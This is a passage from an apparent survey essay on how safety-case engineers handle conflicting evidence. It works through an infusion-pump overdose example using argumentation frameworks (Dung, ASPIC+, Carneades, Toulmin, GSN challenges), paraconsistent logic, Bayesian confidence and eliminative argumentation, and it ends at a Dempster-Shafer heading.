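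- *S* defends an argument *X* if, for every argument that attacks *X*, some argument in *S* attacks the attacker.
- *S* is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members.
- *S* is a complete extension if it is admissible and contains every argument that it defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension.
- A preferred extension is a complete extension that is not part of any larger one.

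Informally, an extension is a position that someone could hold without contradicting herself and with an answer to every attack. The grounded extension is the most cautious of these. Dung proved that every framework has exactly one grounded extension, as Beirlaen, Heyninck and Straßer (2017) note in *Reasoning by Cases in Structured Argumentation*. A framework may have several preferred extensions, each the fullest version of one side's position.

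For a small framework, a reviewer can find the grounded extension by hand, with three labels.

1. Label an argument "in" if it has no attackers, or if all its attackers are already "out".
2. Label an argument "out" if some argument that is "in" attacks it.
3. Repeat both steps until no label changes.
4. Label whatever is left "undecided".

The arguments labelled "in" form the grounded extension. The first step contains the main idea, which logicians call reinstatement. An argument that has lost its standing regains it once something else defeats its attackers.

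### The pump under Dung's rules

In the pump example, report F attacks argument A, which rests on the bench tests. A does not attack F in return, because 10,000 clean tests do not show that a hospital log is wrong. Until the manufacturer replies, F is therefore accepted ("in") and A is rejected ("out").

In version 1, L attacks F and nothing attacks L. L is therefore in, which makes F out and A in. The reviewer may then accept claim C, that the pump never exceeds the set dose.

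Dung's rules accept C, whereas the published table of Assurance 2.0 leaves it unsupported on the same facts. The disagreement is about the burden of proof. A broken sensor does not show that the patient got the right dose, but under Dung's rules C is still accepted because the bench tests support it and no surviving argument opposes them. Under Assurance 2.0, someone still has to establish that there was no overdose. This stricter treatment seems right when the claim contains "never" and a patient may have been harmed, but it would be excessive for a claim such as "the pump is usually accurate".

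In version 2, F and L attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so the labelling cannot start. The grounded extension is empty and all three arguments are undecided. The two preferred extensions are {A, L}, the manufacturer's story, in which the sensor was broken and the bench tests stand, and {F}, the hospital's story. {L} alone is admissible, but L defends A against F, so any complete extension that contains L must also contain A.

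| Situation | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions | Label of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| F alone attacks A | {F} | {F} | Out |
| Version 1: L also attacks F | {A, L} | {A, L} | In |
| Version 2: F and L attack each other | Empty | {A, L} and {F} | Undecided |
| Version 2, with L preferred to F | {A, L} | {A, L} | In |
| Version 2, with F preferred to L | {F} | {F} | Out |

(The labels in the last column are those of the grounded extension. The last two rows assume that a preference can cancel the weaker side's attack, which depends on how the engineers write the arguments.)

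### Cautious and credulous acceptance

When there are several preferred extensions, an argument is sceptically, or cautiously, justified if it belongs to all of them, and credulously justified if it belongs to at least one. In version 2, A and F are both credulously justified, so the manufacturer and the hospital could each truthfully report that the analysis supports its position.

*Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation* (Ho and Schlobach, 2025) gives an example in which a credulous answer is useful. A university's records imply that Victor is a researcher, because he teaches a graduate course and only full professors do that. The same records imply that he is a teaching assistant, and teaching assistants cannot be researchers. When asked, the paper's system answers that Victor is possibly a researcher. That is a sensible answer to a query about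 an inconsistent database, but the same standard would be useless for approving a pump, because almost any claim with one persistent defender would pass.

Credulous acceptance is a better standard for hazards. A hospital has reason to act on a possible overdose even if the manufacturer has a coherent account in which no overdose occurred. One could reasonably require cautious acceptance for safety claims but only credulous acceptance for reasons for alarm.

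Ho and Schlobach grade answers more finely than this. They take the largest sets of statements that are consistent together. An answer is "possible" if it follows from at least one of these sets, "plausible" if it follows from every one, and among the "surest" if it follows from what all the sets have in common. A similar distinction is useful in version 2. If L is right, the hospital's sensor was broken. If F is right, the manufacturer's meter was broken. Either way, somebody was using a broken instrument. This conclusion follows in both preferred extensions, although no single argument for it belongs to both. The grounded extension is empty, so the conclusion does not follow from it. A hospital that reads the preferred extensions cautiously learns nothing about the pump, but has good reason not to rely on either device until both have been checked.

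### How ASPIC+ builds the attacks

Dung's theory takes the arrows as given, but in a real safety case somebody has to decide where they go, and that takes most of the effort. ASPIC+, a framework developed by Prakken, Modgil and others, derives the arrows from the contents of the arguments.

An author supplies premises and two kinds of inference rule. A strict rule, written with →, is a deductive step, and a defeasible rule, written with ⇒, is one that good counter-reasons can defeat. Chains of rules form arguments. The three pump arguments could look like this:

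- **A:** the pump passed 10,000 bench tests ⇒ it never exceeds the set dose.
- **F:** the log shows an overdose, and the sensor was working ⇒ the pump gave an overdose → it sometimes exceeds the set dose.
- **L:** the meter showed a fault in the sensor, and the meter was working ⇒ the sensor was not working.

An opponent can undermine an uncertain premise, undercut a defeasible step or rebut its conclusion. Opponents cannot attack strict steps, such as the last step of F.

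According to Modgil and Prakken, an attack by *X* on *Y* normally defeats *Y* unless *Y* is preferred to *X*. The one-way arrow from F to A depends on such a preference. Somebody could extend A with the strict step "so it gave no overdose that day", and the extended argument would rebut F. To keep the arrow one-way, the author has to prefer a recorded event to a generalisation from a sample. Few engineers would object, but this is a judgement that the simple diagram doesn't show.

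Modgil and Prakken hold that undercutting attacks, by contrast, succeed whatever the preferences. Their example is Pollock's red light, which gives a reason not to infer an object's colour from its appearance. Such an attack already amounts to a preference for not drawing the inference, so it would make no sense to let a second preference overrule it.

This is awkward for version 2, because two teams could agree on every fact and preference and still get different answers if they wrote the case down differently. If the engineers list "the sensor was working" and "the meter was working" as ordinary premises, as above, F and L undermine each other, and a preference for L cancels F's attack and restores A. But they could write the same facts as exceptions, so that a log shows what happened unless the sensor was broken, and a meter reading is reliable unless the meter was broken. F and L then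 undercut each other, both attacks succeed regardless of preference, and A stays undecided. A reviewer would therefore need to check the encoding as carefully as the evidence.

F and L remain incompatible even when a preference decides between them. Modgil and Prakken insist that a failed attack still means the two arguments cannot both be accepted. The preference only determines which one is accepted.

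### What could justify preferring the manufacturer's reply

Everything in version 2 now depends on the preference between L and F. Modgil and Prakken mention several possible grounds for preferences: the priority of one legal rule over another, an ordering of values, the reliability of sources, and the principle that more specific information overrides more general information.

Specificity gives no reason to prefer either argument, since both concern particular instruments on a particular day. The engineers could defend preferring L on grounds of reliability if the meter had a recent calibration certificate and the sensor had none. But in version 2, nobody has any other information about either device. If somebody does find a certificate, it is new evidence that belongs in the safety case, and the team has then begun to resolve the conflict as Rushby recommends.

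The conflict could still be resolved by an ordering of values. The hospital might prefer F because trusting a dangerous pump is worse than withdrawing a sound one. That policy is reasonable, and under it A is out. But it doesn't establish which instrument was broken, and a report should not present it as if it did. The only comparable reason I can see to prefer L is the manufacturer's interest in selling pumps.

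Prakken and colleagues assume that the priorities between rules are uncontroversial. They say this holds for a fair number of the risk assessments they have seen but may not hold in general, and they point to a variant of ASPIC+ in which people can also argue about the priorities. The assumption looks weakest in cases like version 2, where two parties with opposed interests are deadlocked.

### Carneades and the burden of proof

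The Carneades system, which Gordon, Prakken and Walton present in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, explicitly assigns each issue its own standard of proof, as courts do. Users give weights to the arguments for and against a statement. Under one standard, "preponderance of evidence", a statement is acceptable if at least one applicable argument for it outweighs every applicable argument against it. A safety team could set a stricter standard than this for claim C and a weaker one for a report of danger.

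Gordon and Walton's *The Carneades Argumentation Framework* divides premises into ordinary premises, presumptions and exceptions. The person who puts forward an argument has to support its ordinary premises. A presumption holds until someone questions it, and an exception blocks the argument only if someone establishes it.

Modgil and Prakken report that Carneades corresponds to ASPIC+ without cycles of defeat, so a user cannot directly enter two arguments that defeat each other. The user has to restate Version 2 as a single issue, whether the hospital's sensor was faulty, with one argument on each side. If the two arguments have equal weight, neither answer meets the standard, and the result depends on how the user classified the premise.

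- If "the sensor was faulty" is an exception, the manufacturer had to establish it and has failed. The log stands, and C falls.
- If "the sensor was working" is an ordinary premise, the hospital had to establish it and has failed. The log drops out, and C stands on the bench tests.

The evidence is the same in both. Deadlocks can still occur in Carneades, but someone must decide which side loses when they do. In safety work, the natural choice is to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to operate the system.

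### Toulmin's model

Safety engineers know Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, published in 1958, much better than any of these logics, since GSN and CAE both draw on it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) still uses it to illustrate inductive arguments. In Toulmin's terms, the manufacturer's argument has six parts:

- **Grounds:** the pump passed 10,000 bench tests.
- **Claim:** it never exceeds the set dose.
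- **Warrant:** pumps that deliver the right dose on the bench also do so on the ward.
- **Backing:** the service records of earlier pumps.
- **Qualifier:** "presumably".
- **Rebuttal:** unless conditions on the ward differ from those on the bench.

Toulmin thought argument could scarcely begin if people demanded justification for every warrant. "Some warrants must be accepted provisionally without further challenge," he wrote. This defends, in general, steps that fall short of deduction. But safety-case notations have mostly dropped the qualifier, the word that marks how strongly a claim is held, so a reader cannot tell from the diagram whether a system is "presumably safe" or "certainly safe".

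*Towards Making Safety Case Arguments Explicit, Precise, and Well Founded*, by Cassano, Maibaum and Grigorova, develops this side of Toulmin for safety cases. It continues work in progress that Cassano and Maibaum presented in *The Definition and Assessment of a Safety Argument* (2014). Cassano and colleagues argue that ordinary first-order logic does not fit the way safety engineers reason. Engineers appeal to expert opinion, which is a fallacy in a formal proof. They also generalise from tests to untested cases, draw conclusions from incomplete information, and withdraw those conclusions later. A defender of deductive steps could reply that all of this belongs in the evidence, but Cassano and colleagues see no good reason to exclude reasoning about evidence from logic.

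They propose attaching Toulmin's rebuttals to the inference steps themselves. One of their examples is an argument that a train ready to depart will eventually depart, given how the signal behaves. One step has the rebuttal "the signal is not visible to the operator". If somebody can derive that statement from the case's premises, the argument is no longer coherent, and its authors have to revise it.

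A drawback of this approach is that two coherent arguments may become incoherent when combined, because the premises of one may support a rebuttal in the other. A reviewer then has to re-examine the combined argument as a whole. If the steps were deductive, she could check them one at a time, which is one of Rushby's main reasons for wanting deductive steps.

Cassano and colleagues think Toulmin's scheme shows where an argument's validity is supposed to come from but provides no way to assess it. They also had not managed to translate any real safety argument into their own calculus, partly because the calculus was unfinished and partly because of the "logical havoc" in the examples they inspected. There is little experimental support for Toulmin's format either. Adelman and colleagues asked people to judge the arguments in two invented magazine articles using Toulmin's scheme, and the results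 were inconclusive.

Bex and Prakken, in *Toulmin Argumentation Logic*, supply the missing method of assessment by translating Toulmin's scheme into ASPIC+, so that Dung's definitions apply. Toulmin was ambiguous about whether a rebuttal only blocks the inference or also supports the opposite conclusion. Bex and Prakken treat it as only blocking the inference. In their logic, an argument can be attacked only by establishing a rebuttal that it already contains. Report F would count against the bench tests only if the manufacturer had written "unless a pump has given an overdose in use" into its argument. This restriction is faithful to Toulmin, but a safety reviewer must be able to raise objections that the argument's author left out. The translation into ASPIC+ makes the other kinds of attack available.

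### Applications in safety and security

Takai and Kido (2014), in *A Supplemental Notation of GSN Aiming for Dealing with Changes*, come closest to using these ideas in a working safety case. They build on Carneades and extend GSN to show how a change to a system can challenge a case that people have already accepted. Their case study suggests that the notation makes such changes easier to manage. The GSN standard had no notation for challenges until version 3. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists the addition under "Dialectic".

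Kawasaki, Moriguchi and Takahashi leave attacks out of the diagram in *A Proposal of a Structuring Notation for a Judgement*. They use GSN to explain court judgements in Japan because its links traditionally show only support, and they argue that nested counter-arguments make it hard to follow how a conclusion was reached. Their diagram of a murder case has "no legitimate defence" as one more thing to establish, whereas a diagram of the dispute would show self-defence attacking the charge. They did not test on readers whether this is easier to follow, but their approach suggests keeping one diagram for the dispute and another for the decision.

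Prakken and colleagues worked out the most complete example, for IT security. Assessors play defender and attacker and argue about whether a card reader in shops meets the requirement that shoppers' PINs stay confidential.

1. The defender argues that the PIN reaches the keypad in confidence, assuming that the customer keeps it secret.
2. The attacker replies that someone could force the customer to reveal it.
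3. The defender adds, as a fact that nobody may attack, that no such attack succeeds. The first argument stands again.
4. The attacker points out that the keypad has no cover, so a bystander can watch.
5. The defender adds a cover to the design, deletes the old rule about the keypad, and argues again from a new rule that requires the cover.

The fifth move makes the device safer. The third move changes only the assumptions and passes responsibility to the customer, yet under the game's rules it counts as an equally good reply. A reviewer of a safety case would want those two victories recorded differently.

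The rules of the game do favour caution in another respect. An attacker's argument needs only to defeat the defender's, but the defender's must strictly defeat the attacker's, which means defeating it without being defeated in return. In version 2 of the pump example, the manufacturer could not play L, because F also defeats L. The manufacturer would have to find a better reply or change the pump.

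Prakken and colleagues prove that the game's outcome agrees with the logic. If a defender's argument for the requirement stands, and neither side can make another move without changing the design or the assumptions, then that argument belongs to the grounded extension. The game also ends when time runs out, which could happen before the players have made every such move, but they expect this to be rare. Their example was small enough to work through by hand, and they had not yet tried the game with practising assessors.

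Recent work has not brought the two fields much closer. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) still describes the semantics of notations like GSN as "largely informal". Argumentation researchers continue to extend ASPIC+, but usually without safety cases in mind. Another logic would be less useful now than a published study in which engineers computed Dung's extensions for a full-sized safety case and compared the results with their reviewers' judgement.

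### When nobody can fix the conflict

Rushby objected that builders should fix a conflict instead of calculating what can be concluded while it stands. He is surely right where they can fix it. If the hospital kept the syringe, for example, somebody should weigh it, and computing preferred extensions instead would be irresponsible.

But some disputes depend on evidence that nobody can yet obtain. The hospital may have thrown the syringe away and scrapped the sensor. Security assessors cannot test what a future attacker will be able to afford. Experts may disagree about a slow form of wear that only ten years of service would reveal. A team that neither redesigns nor withdraws the system then has to accept some residual doubt. In doing so, it decides to proceed while experts disagree, and it has to judge how the doubt affects the rest of the case. Defeasible logic at least makes that judgement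 explicit and repeatable.

The reply is that "accepted" means very little here. An argument is "in" if it has survived the objections entered so far, whether ten hostile reviewers spent a year on it or nobody looked. In version 1, L is in only because nobody has questioned the manufacturer's meter. In version 2, the hospital questions it, and one additional finding is enough to change C from accepted to undecided. A manufacturer could exploit this by replying to every objection and then closing the file.

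A reviewer can work out part of the problem by calculation. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel (2026), in *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises*, study cases in which nobody knows whether certain premises or rules hold. Each way of settling the uncertain ones gives a different framework, called a completion, and the reviewer can see which conclusions survive in all of them. She could enter "the meter was broken" as an uncertain premise in version 1. C survives only in the completion without that premise, so the hospital would know that the meter was worth checking before anyone had found fault with it.

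Proietti and Yuste-Ginel also show why the uncertainty should attach to premises and rules instead of whole arguments. If the meter was broken, all the arguments that rely on its readings fail together, and a model that treats each argument's uncertainty as independent cannot represent this shared failure. Their results are mathematical and do not concern safety cases. The results apply only to doubts that somebody has thought to list, so a reviewer who relies on a defeasible conclusion still needs to know how hard people looked for objections before computing it.

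## The view that conflicts can be recorded and contained

Some work on a safety case can continue while the disputed claim is unresolved. Engineers still have to write the parts about the pump's battery and alarm, and they can do so without knowing whether the overdose in report F happened. Researchers on software requirements have developed an approach that lets a team leave a contradiction in the record for a time, provided the team marks it, keeps it from affecting other work, and later reconsiders whether the risk is still acceptable.

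### Why software teams live with contradictions

A large software project produces specifications, diagrams, code, test plans and manuals, and different people revise them at different times. In *Making Inconsistency Respectable in Software Development*, Nuseibeh, Easterbrook and Russo call it an inconsistency when such documents break a relationship that should hold between them. This includes logical contradictions, but also code written before the review board approved the requirements.

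Nuseibeh and colleagues argue that trying to keep everything consistent at all times is counterproductive. A change to one module can affect other modules, the test scripts and the user manual, and nobody can update all of them at once. A team that insists on early agreement may also commit to a design prematurely or overlook what some users need. They worry most about unnoticed inconsistencies, because nobody can assess the risk these pose.

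These are easy to miss, because comparing documents in pairs is not enough to find them. The pump example shows why:

- **C:** the pump never exceeds the set dose.
- **F:** a pump of this model gave an overdose.
- **R:** if F is true, C is false.

These three statements cannot all be true, but any two of them can, so a reviewer who compared them two at a time would find no contradiction.

A team that finds an inconsistency and does not resolve it immediately has four options, according to Nuseibeh and colleagues:

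- **Ignore** it, if fixing it would cost too much for the small risk it poses.
- **Defer** it, flagging the affected parts while somebody looks for more information.
- **Circumvent** it, by changing or disabling the consistency rule if the rule is wrong or has an exception.
- **Ameliorate** it, by adding information that reduces the harm without removing the conflict.

For a possible overdose, only deferring and ameliorating seem defensible. The manufacturer could defer the conflict while it examines the sensor, and ameliorate it by telling nurses to check the delivered volume by hand.

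### Two conflicts in NASA software

Nuseibeh and colleagues carried out three case studies of NASA software specifications. In the first, on software for the International Space Station, a flowchart no longer matched the text it was supposed to illustrate. The specification was about 300 pages long, and a typical review raised several hundred issues, too many to fix. The developers added a note that the text was definitive wherever the two differed. Adding the note took little effort and let them close the issue without tracking it further, although someone who read only the flowchart could still be misled.

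A conflict in the design of a deep space probe is closer to what a safety case has to deal with. The probe had a main processor and a backup meant to take over if the main one failed.

1. To allow for hardware delays, the software waited three seconds before it counted an operation as complete.
2. If a fault occurred within three seconds of the end of a critical sequence, the main processor would go back and repeat the last section.
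3. The backup should have done the same, but by then it had already suspended itself.

The conflict would not matter if every critical sequence ended with a delay, but nobody had written the sequences yet. The researchers therefore recommended waiting until the sequences were written and then repeating the risk analysis. The need to revisit the decision was recorded.

Rushby could accept this, since Assurance 2.0 also tolerates open doubts while a team is building its case. He would find the flowchart harder to accept, because nobody planned to correct it. Under Assurance 2.0, the developers would at least have to justify it in writing as a residual doubt.

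### Markers and labels

A contradiction is contained only if the people who might rely on it know about it. *Tolerating Inconsistency* (Balzer, 1991) proposed "pollution markers" for this purpose. According to *Managing Inconsistent Specifications* (Hunter and Nuseibeh, 1995), the markers point out inconsistent data to people or programs that may help to resolve it, and screen the data from parts of a program that are sensitive to it.

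In the pump's safety case, a marker on C would affect the top claim, which depends on C, but not the section about the battery. The manufacturer's engineers could therefore keep writing, but the hospital could not use the case to approve the pump. This seriously limits what containment can do for a safety case, because the top claim usually depends on nearly everything below it.

Hunter and Nuseibeh object that Balzer's method provides little analysis of the inconsistencies it marks. They give every premise a label, and every conclusion carries the labels of the premises behind it. Their worked case is an ordering system for a wine warehouse, where three people have stated rules:

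- **The managing director** wants a credit check on any customer who is neither a government body nor a company that pays promptly.
- **The logistics manager** forbids the release of wine to customers without a good credit rating.
- **The chief wine taster** wants the warehouse to release any wine that a customer orders near the end of its shelf life.

A company called Acme, which pays late and has no good credit rating, orders ten cases of Bordeaux that will soon be past their best. The rules imply both that the warehouse should release the wine and that it should not. If the facts about the order are right, the labels trace the contradiction to rules from the logistics manager and the wine taster. The rules also imply that Acme needs a credit check, and the labels show that this conclusion uses neither of those rules. Programmers can therefore write the credit-check procedure before the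 manager and the taster settle their dispute.

Hunter and Nuseibeh add rules that link kinds of inconsistency to actions. They suggest, for example, that the more senior of two staff members should decide if a conflict between them persists. Deferring to seniority would not show whether a patient received an overdose, but a similar rule could alert the manufacturer's safety engineer whenever a field report contradicts a claim. Their warehouse example is small and, as they admit, somewhat artificial, and they had not yet tried the method on a large industrial project.

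### Belnap's four values

Anyone who reasons from a contradictory record needs a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. One of the best known has four truth values, which the logician Nuel Belnap proposed in 1977 for a computer that receives information from several sources. For each statement, the computer records whether any source has reported it true and whether any source has reported it false.

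| Value | "True" box | "False" box | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Ticked | Empty | F, which the hospital log reports |
| False | Empty | Ticked | "The pump failed a bench test" |
| Both | Ticked | Ticked | C |
| Neither | Empty | Empty | A claim that nobody has investigated |

C has the value "both" because the bench tests report it as true, while F and R together report it as false. The values describe what the sources have reported, so "both" does not mean that the pump does and does not exceed the set dose.

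To see how this blocks explosion, suppose that P has the value "both" and Q is false. "P or Q" gets a tick in its "true" box because P has one there, and not-P gets one because P has a tick in its "false" box. In classical logic, not-P would rule out P, so Q would have to be true. Here, though, P's tick in the "true" box is enough to explain the tick for "P or Q". Q has no tick in its "true" box, so the computer does not conclude Q.

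Assurance 2.0's rules make C "unsupported" both when the evidence conflicts and when nobody has looked for any. Belnap's four values also distinguish these situations, giving C the value "both" in the first and "neither" in the second, so the team knows whether it has to settle a dispute or collect its first evidence.

But Belnap's logic gives up an inference that engineers use all the time. A technician who knows that the fault is in the valve or the sensor, and then rules out the valve, concludes that it is in the sensor. In Belnap's logic she can't do this without also establishing that "the fault is in the valve" does not have the value "both". *Reasoning with inconsistency in structured text* (Hunter, 2000) observes that every way of reasoning with inconsistency compromises classical logic in some way. Hunter and Nuseibeh choose a different compromise in their "quasi-classical" logic.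 It keeps the technician's inference but allows the step from P to "P or Q" only at the end of a derivation, so nobody can introduce an arbitrary "P or Q" and then use it to derive Q.

A more serious problem for safety cases is that a conclusion can have the value "true" even when a claim supporting it has the value "both". Suppose the case contains the rule "if C is true, nurses may leave the pump unattended". C has a tick in its "true" box, so the conclusion gets one too. No source has reported the conclusion as false, so its value is "true" rather than "both". The logic has prevented explosion, but somebody who reads only the conclusion has no warning that its support is in dispute, so the team would still need labels or pollution markers.

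The four values also do not help with the manufacturer's reply L, that the sensor behind the log was faulty. L is a reason to distrust the log, but it does not report that F is false. C keeps the value "both" in both version 1 and version 2 unless somebody decides to remove the log's report. Dung's rules, by contrast, distinguish a reply that nobody disputes from a deadlock.

### Maximal consistent subsets

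Another option is to keep classical logic but apply it only to parts of the record that contain no contradiction. A maximal consistent subset is a set of premises that contains no contradiction, but would contain one if any other premise from the record were added. Ho and Schlobach's grades of answers, from "possible" to "surest", rely on the same idea. The premises C, F and R have three maximal consistent subsets.

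| Subset | What follows |
|---|---|
| C and F | C |
| C and R | C, and F is false |
| F and R | Not C |

Neither C nor not-C follows from every one of the three subsets, so a cautious reviewer concludes nothing about the dose. If the record also contains the premise "the battery lasts eight hours", that premise belongs to every subset and she can still use it. Adding L does not change the result for C, because a faulty sensor is consistent with each of the three statements.

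C follows from two of the three subsets, but this majority is not evidence about the pump, because it depends on how somebody wrote down the premises. R only spells out what "never" means, and nobody would seriously give it up. If the reviewer keeps R fixed, only "C and R" and "F and R" are left, and C follows from just one of them.

Hunter and Nuseibeh distinguish conclusions that follow from every subset from "free" conclusions, which use only premises outside any conflict. Suppose one hospital record states that the pump was running and gave an overdose, and another states that it was running and gave the right dose. Both records imply that the pump was running, so that conclusion follows from every subset, but it is not free because both records are in dispute. The statement about the battery is free. A team that wanted to contain a conflict strictly would build only on free conclusions,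 because if both records turned out to be unreliable, nothing would support the claim that the pump was running.

### Challenges on a GSN diagram

Safety engineers can record conflicts with the dialectic extension that SCSC added to GSN in 2021. Slides on the new version, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), link the extension to Charles Haddon-Cave's criticisms of bias in safety cases. Haddon-Cave had led an inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft.

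A dashed arrow represents a challenge. It runs from a claim or a piece of evidence to the target of the challenge, which may be a link between two other elements or an earlier challenge. A cross marks an element or a link as defeated. For the pump, an engineer would draw an arrow from F to C and put a cross on C, then draw a second arrow from L to F.

The team chooses the process that determines how a challenge affects its target. In SCSC's example, a challenge defeats its target as soon as somebody draws it, and the target recovers if a later challenge defeats the first. In version 1, the cross would therefore move from C to F, and C would be valid again, as it is under Dung's rules. SCSC also allows processes in which a challenge only raises a doubt that somebody still has to consider.

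Version 2 is difficult to draw because F and L challenge each other, and SCSC's layout guidance rules out loops. The hospital could avoid the loop by entering its finding about the meter as a new challenge to L. Under the illustrative process, this would defeat L, restore F and put the cross back on C, but only until the manufacturer added another challenge, so the result would depend on who added the last one.

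SCSC leaves experts to judge how a successful challenge affects the rest of the diagram. It gives the example of a claim with three supports, which concern the product, the development process and evidence from the field. If a challenge defeats the field evidence, experts could follow the guidance and either accept the claim with weaker support or reject it. SCSC asks them to record their reasons and suggests doing so in the text that accompanies the diagram.

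Challenges may remain in a finished safety case as residual doubts that the team has accepted. If one of them invalidates part of the argument, the team should update the case or otherwise acknowledge the shortfall, for instance with additional safeguards. SCSC also suggests tools that hide the details of old challenges. These would make a large diagram easier to read, but people could more easily forget an unanswered challenge.

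### When containment becomes permanent

A team that has recorded a conflict and protected the rest of its work from it has less reason to resolve it. In the NASA projects, Nuseibeh and colleagues found that some inconsistencies never get fixed, though they had assumed that inconsistencies would be temporary. Developers often answered a reported inconsistency by explaining why it did not matter or claiming they had already fixed it. Some of these replies led to useful discussions and others were attempts to save face, and the researchers found it hard to tell them apart.

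The risk of leaving a conflict open can also change. Engineers may tolerate a conflict for good reasons in one system, then reuse the software in another where those reasons no longer hold, as happened with the Ariane 5 rocket. Nuseibeh and colleagues say that teams would ideally monitor every open inconsistency for such changes, but the tools of the time could not do this. They therefore advise teams to choose points in advance at which to reconsider the decision. Resolved conflicts may need another look too. *Using ViewPoints for Inconsistency Management* (Easterbrook and Nuseibeh, 1996) notes that a resolved inconsistency "might not stay resolved" as a specification evolves.

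Defenders of containment can reply that every recorded conflict needs an owner and a date. The review points cover the date, but Nuseibeh and colleagues do not require an owner, and SCSC's guidance asks for neither. An entry for the pump might look like this:

- **Conflict:** report F contradicts claim C.
- **Affected:** C, the top claim and any other claim that relies on C.
- **Owner:** the manufacturer's head of safety.
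- **Review:** in 14 days, or immediately if another hospital reports an overdose.
- **If still open:** the manufacturer withdraws C, and the hospital switches to another pump.

The last line matters most because it makes the manufacturer worse off if the review is delayed. Without it, the owner could postpone the review indefinitely while the hospital went on using the pump. Someone outside the company should also have to approve any extension, because the head of safety works for the party with the most to lose if the logged concern turns out to be right.

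## The view that a conflict should lower confidence

An entry in a conflict log shows the hospital that claim C is in dispute, but not how much the dispute matters. Some engineers think report F makes it less likely that the pump never exceeds the set dose, and that a good method should estimate how much less likely.

Verbal and numerical estimates can both mislead. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example of each. During the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, and the misunderstanding contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious worries about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that left those worries out.

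### Bayes' rule and the pump

Suppose the bench tests have made the manufacturer's engineers 95% confident in C. They then estimate how likely a hospital log is to show an overdose. If C is true, the log must be wrong, and they give this a probability of 0.01. If C is false, they give it 0.2. (All these numbers are invented.) Bayes' rule yields

*P(C | log) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2) = 0.0095 / 0.0195 ≈ 0.49*

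The odds on C were 19 to 1. The log is 20 times more likely if C is false, so the odds fall to just below even. A second log from another hospital, with an independent sensor, would divide the odds by 20 again, lowering the probability of C to about 4.5%. Dung's rules can't represent this difference, because one undefeated attack already defeats the bench-test argument and a second changes nothing.

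The calculation also covers reply L. If the sensor was faulty, the log is not evidence about the pump, and confidence returns to 0.95. If the sensor was working, the overdose was real and C is false. In version 2, where the sensor and the meter each give reason to doubt the other, assessors with no other information might assign 50% to each possibility. Their confidence in C would then be half of 0.95, or 0.475.

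| Situation | Confidence in C |
|---|---|
| Before the log | 0.95 |
| The log, with no reply | 0.49 |
| Version 1: the sensor was faulty | 0.95 |
| Version 2: the sensor and the meter are equally credible | 0.475 |

The last figure is almost the same as the figure with no reply. This seems right, since a reply as doubtful as the log should not help the manufacturer much.

The weak point is the assumed error rate of 0.01. Confidence after the log is 9% if ward sensors wrongly record an overdose one time in a thousand, but 83% if they do so one time in twenty. The manufacturer may not know which rate is closer to the truth, and it would benefit from assuming the higher one.

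Larger problems need a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which others. Bloomfield and Rushby build one for software testing, again with invented numbers. In their model, the software still has a 59% probability of being correct after a failed test, because the test oracle, the means of telling a pass from a failure, is poor and many failures are false alarms. They then add a check that the specification is clear enough to test against, which improves the oracle and lowers the probability after a failed test to 36%. The exact figures mean little, but the team can see from the model that it should work on the oracle before arguing about the software.

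### Eliminative argumentation

Confidence can also come from removing doubts instead of estimating probabilities. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, base confidence in a safety case on this principle, and Goodenough defines confidence in his slides as "absence of doubt". A team lists every defeater it can think of and then looks for grounds to eliminate each one. For the pump, the list might begin:

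1. The test rig could not register an overdose.
2. The software on sale differs from the software tested.
3. A low battery changes the dose.
4. The motor speeds up as it wears.
5. A pump of this model gave an overdose in a hospital.

If the manufacturer eliminates the first four, some researchers write the result as 4|5, which means that four of the five identified defeaters have been eliminated. They call this a Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon.

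*Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) traces the idea to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who meant something different by it. Cohen's example is Karl von Frisch's study of whether bees can tell colours apart. Bees returned to sugar on a blue card, and von Frisch varied the shape, the smell and other features to find out whether something besides colour was guiding them. Each new kind of circumstance could raise the support for his hypothesis, but repeating an old one could not. This standard usefully corrects the manufacturer's argument, because under it 10,000 tests on the same bench count for little more than one.

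Cohen's numbers, however, are ranks. He orders the tests, starting with the one most likely to expose a false hypothesis, and each test includes all the earlier ones. The hospital report would surely come near the top of any such list for C. If it came first, C would fail the first test and have a rank of zero, no matter how many of the other doubts the manufacturer had removed, whereas the simple count gives C four out of five.

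Cohen had considered a simple count and rejected it, partly because some variables matter far more than others. A patient's medical history, for instance, may reveal more than her pregnancy status about whether a drug is toxic. He also saw no basis for comparing counts between fields, so 4|5 for a pump and 4|5 for a railway signal need not represent the same confidence. Ranks can't be added or multiplied, although some proposals for safety cases do arithmetic with the counts. Graydon recommends giving the newer measure another name and telling regulators and developers that its validity still needs careful study.

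The count also discourages teams from looking for new doubts. A team that has eliminated all five doubts on its list scores 5|5. It keeps that perfect score if it stops looking, but drops to 5|6 if it thinks of a sixth.

The list seems more useful than the score. BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for safety-critical products, used eliminative argumentation and reports that its assurance case uncovered more than twenty problems it had missed before. In one of them, programmers sometimes had to change and resubmit code after a review, but the static analysis results (the output of tools that check code without running it) were not always republished. The programmers had noticed this and felt uneasy, but it had seemed too minor to report as a safety issue. Asking for their doubts gave them a reason to mention it. This is the company's own account, though, and a second look by another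 method might have found many of the same problems.

### Dempster-Shafer theory and strong conflict

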